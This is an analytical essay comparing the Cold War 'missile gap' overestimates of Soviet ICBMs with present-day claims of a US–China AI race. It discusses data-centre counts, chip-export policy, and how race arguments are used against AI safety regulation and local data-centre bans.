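By February 1960 the intelligence agencies were forecasting how many launchers the Soviet Union would actually have. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares that forecast with what analysts later established.

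| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Analysts had seen the Soviet Union keep testing its first ICBM and assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. But Soviet leaders had decided to build very few and wait for a smaller model, because the missile was enormous and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed in February 1959 that mass production had begun, and the CIA accepted the claim as fact in papers that year.

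There were reasons for doubt at the time. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would require many factories and up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. The Air Force answered that American spies were missing the evidence, which was hard to disprove while large parts of the Soviet Union remained unphotographed. In May 1960 the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which ended the flights over their territory.

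Satellites provided their first usable photographs that August. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, said the missile gap was a hoax. On 21 September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Even that was too high, but their new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the true figure of 91. The Air Force still expected about 250.

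Several people and institutions had gained from the high estimates. Air Force generals used them to attack President Eisenhower's defence policy and won the support of influential senators, including Stuart Symington, Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. Kennedy spoke of a "missile gap" in August 1958, while preparing to run for re-election to the Senate. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, later Kennedy's defence secretary, said that Symington had leaked the Air Force's figures to Kennedy. In 1959 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 missiles by 1963 against 130 American ones. Khrushchev gained too, because the estimates made his handful of missiles look like a large force.

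But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a number is wrong, and people can also have motives to give low numbers. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their forecasts were much lower. Parkinson and Potter think that every service's dissent in the 1960 estimate suited its own short-term interests, but the Army and Navy still came much closer to the truth.

The United States kept building after it learned that it was ahead. General Thomas Power, who commanded its nuclear bombers and missiles, wanted 10,000 of the new Minuteman ICBMs, and the country eventually built about 1,000, according to Gresham. The Soviet Union then built up its own force, which had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to a declassified estimate on The Black Vault, a website that collects government documents. By then, American forecasts had gone from being too high to being too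 low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that analysts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

The false count may therefore have contributed to a real race. In Richardson's equations a country reacts to its rival's arms, but governments can react only to what they believe their rival has. Belief in the missile gap probably wasn't the only cause, since Penkovsky had also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

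### How far the comparison with AI holds

People who think American fears about Chinese AI are exaggerated often compare them to the missile gap. Some of the same mistakes recur. The count of more than 250 Chinese AI data centres "built or announced" mixes what exists with what China might build, much as the early missile estimates did. American analysts also misjudged where the Soviet Union was strong. By September 1961 it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe, but few launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. Similarly, China's strength in robots or electricity may be real but not give it the best models.

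The AI gap is less different from the missile gap than it looks, because the missile gap was also mainly a forecast. Most counts of AI show the United States ahead, whether they measure data centres (5,427 to 449), computing power or models, and the people who worry about China mostly fear losing that lead. Even the agencies that predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles thought in early 1960 that only about ten were ready.

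Estimates of a rival can be too low as well as too high. The US Commerce Department's forecast of Chinese chip production in 2025 was far too low, and anyone who distrusted high estimates because of the missile gap would have made the error larger.

The argument about AI will also be harder to settle than the one about missiles. A photograph could show whether a launch site existed, and one launcher was roughly as dangerous as another. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not which model is running inside or how good it is. ICBMs also had no commercial customers, so building one was evidence of what a government wanted, whereas a new data centre may reflect only commercial demand for AI.

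### Race claims in American politics

Companies that agree there is a race with China use that claim to support opposite policies, so the claim alone doesn't show which policy is right. Anthropic concludes that the United States should deny China advanced chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The idea of a race with China has been most useful to opponents of regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 advertisements for a ten-year ban on state AI laws made the same argument, Lawfare reports, and Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China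 was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this reasoning also reduces international agreements to statements of principle.

Many of the people who say this probably believe it, as Transformer accepts. But a race would be a reason to reject a safety rule only if the rule slowed American developers enough to matter. Scott Alexander estimates that testing and disclosure rules would add at most 2% to the cost of training. If they add 2% and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, they shorten the American lead by about three days. A rule that delayed every new model by six months would shorten it by far more.

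Companies also cite China when they want to build. OpenAI mentioned the country more than 30 times in its proposals for the AI Action Plan, and gave competition with it as a reason to build data centres faster and relax copyright limits on training data. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later decided this was just a sales pitch. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks said banning data centres was a way to lose the AI race.

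Opponents of data centres use the counts to argue the reverse, as the resident of Linn Valley did. They say that if the United States has 12 times as many data centres as China, it can safely stop building. That doesn't follow, because a count of data centres doesn't measure how quickly China is growing. If the United States had seven times China's compute and added no more, while China's kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, China would catch up in a little over two years. A ban only on new buildings would have a smaller effect, since companies could still put better chips into the buildings they have.

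Few towns face a choice of that size. American AI data centres added roughly 10,000 MW of power capacity in 2025, so a town that turns away a 100 MW project blocks about 1% of a year's growth. The developer may well build it somewhere else. The project's effects on the town's electricity bills, water and jobs are a much better basis for the decision than the number of data centres in China.
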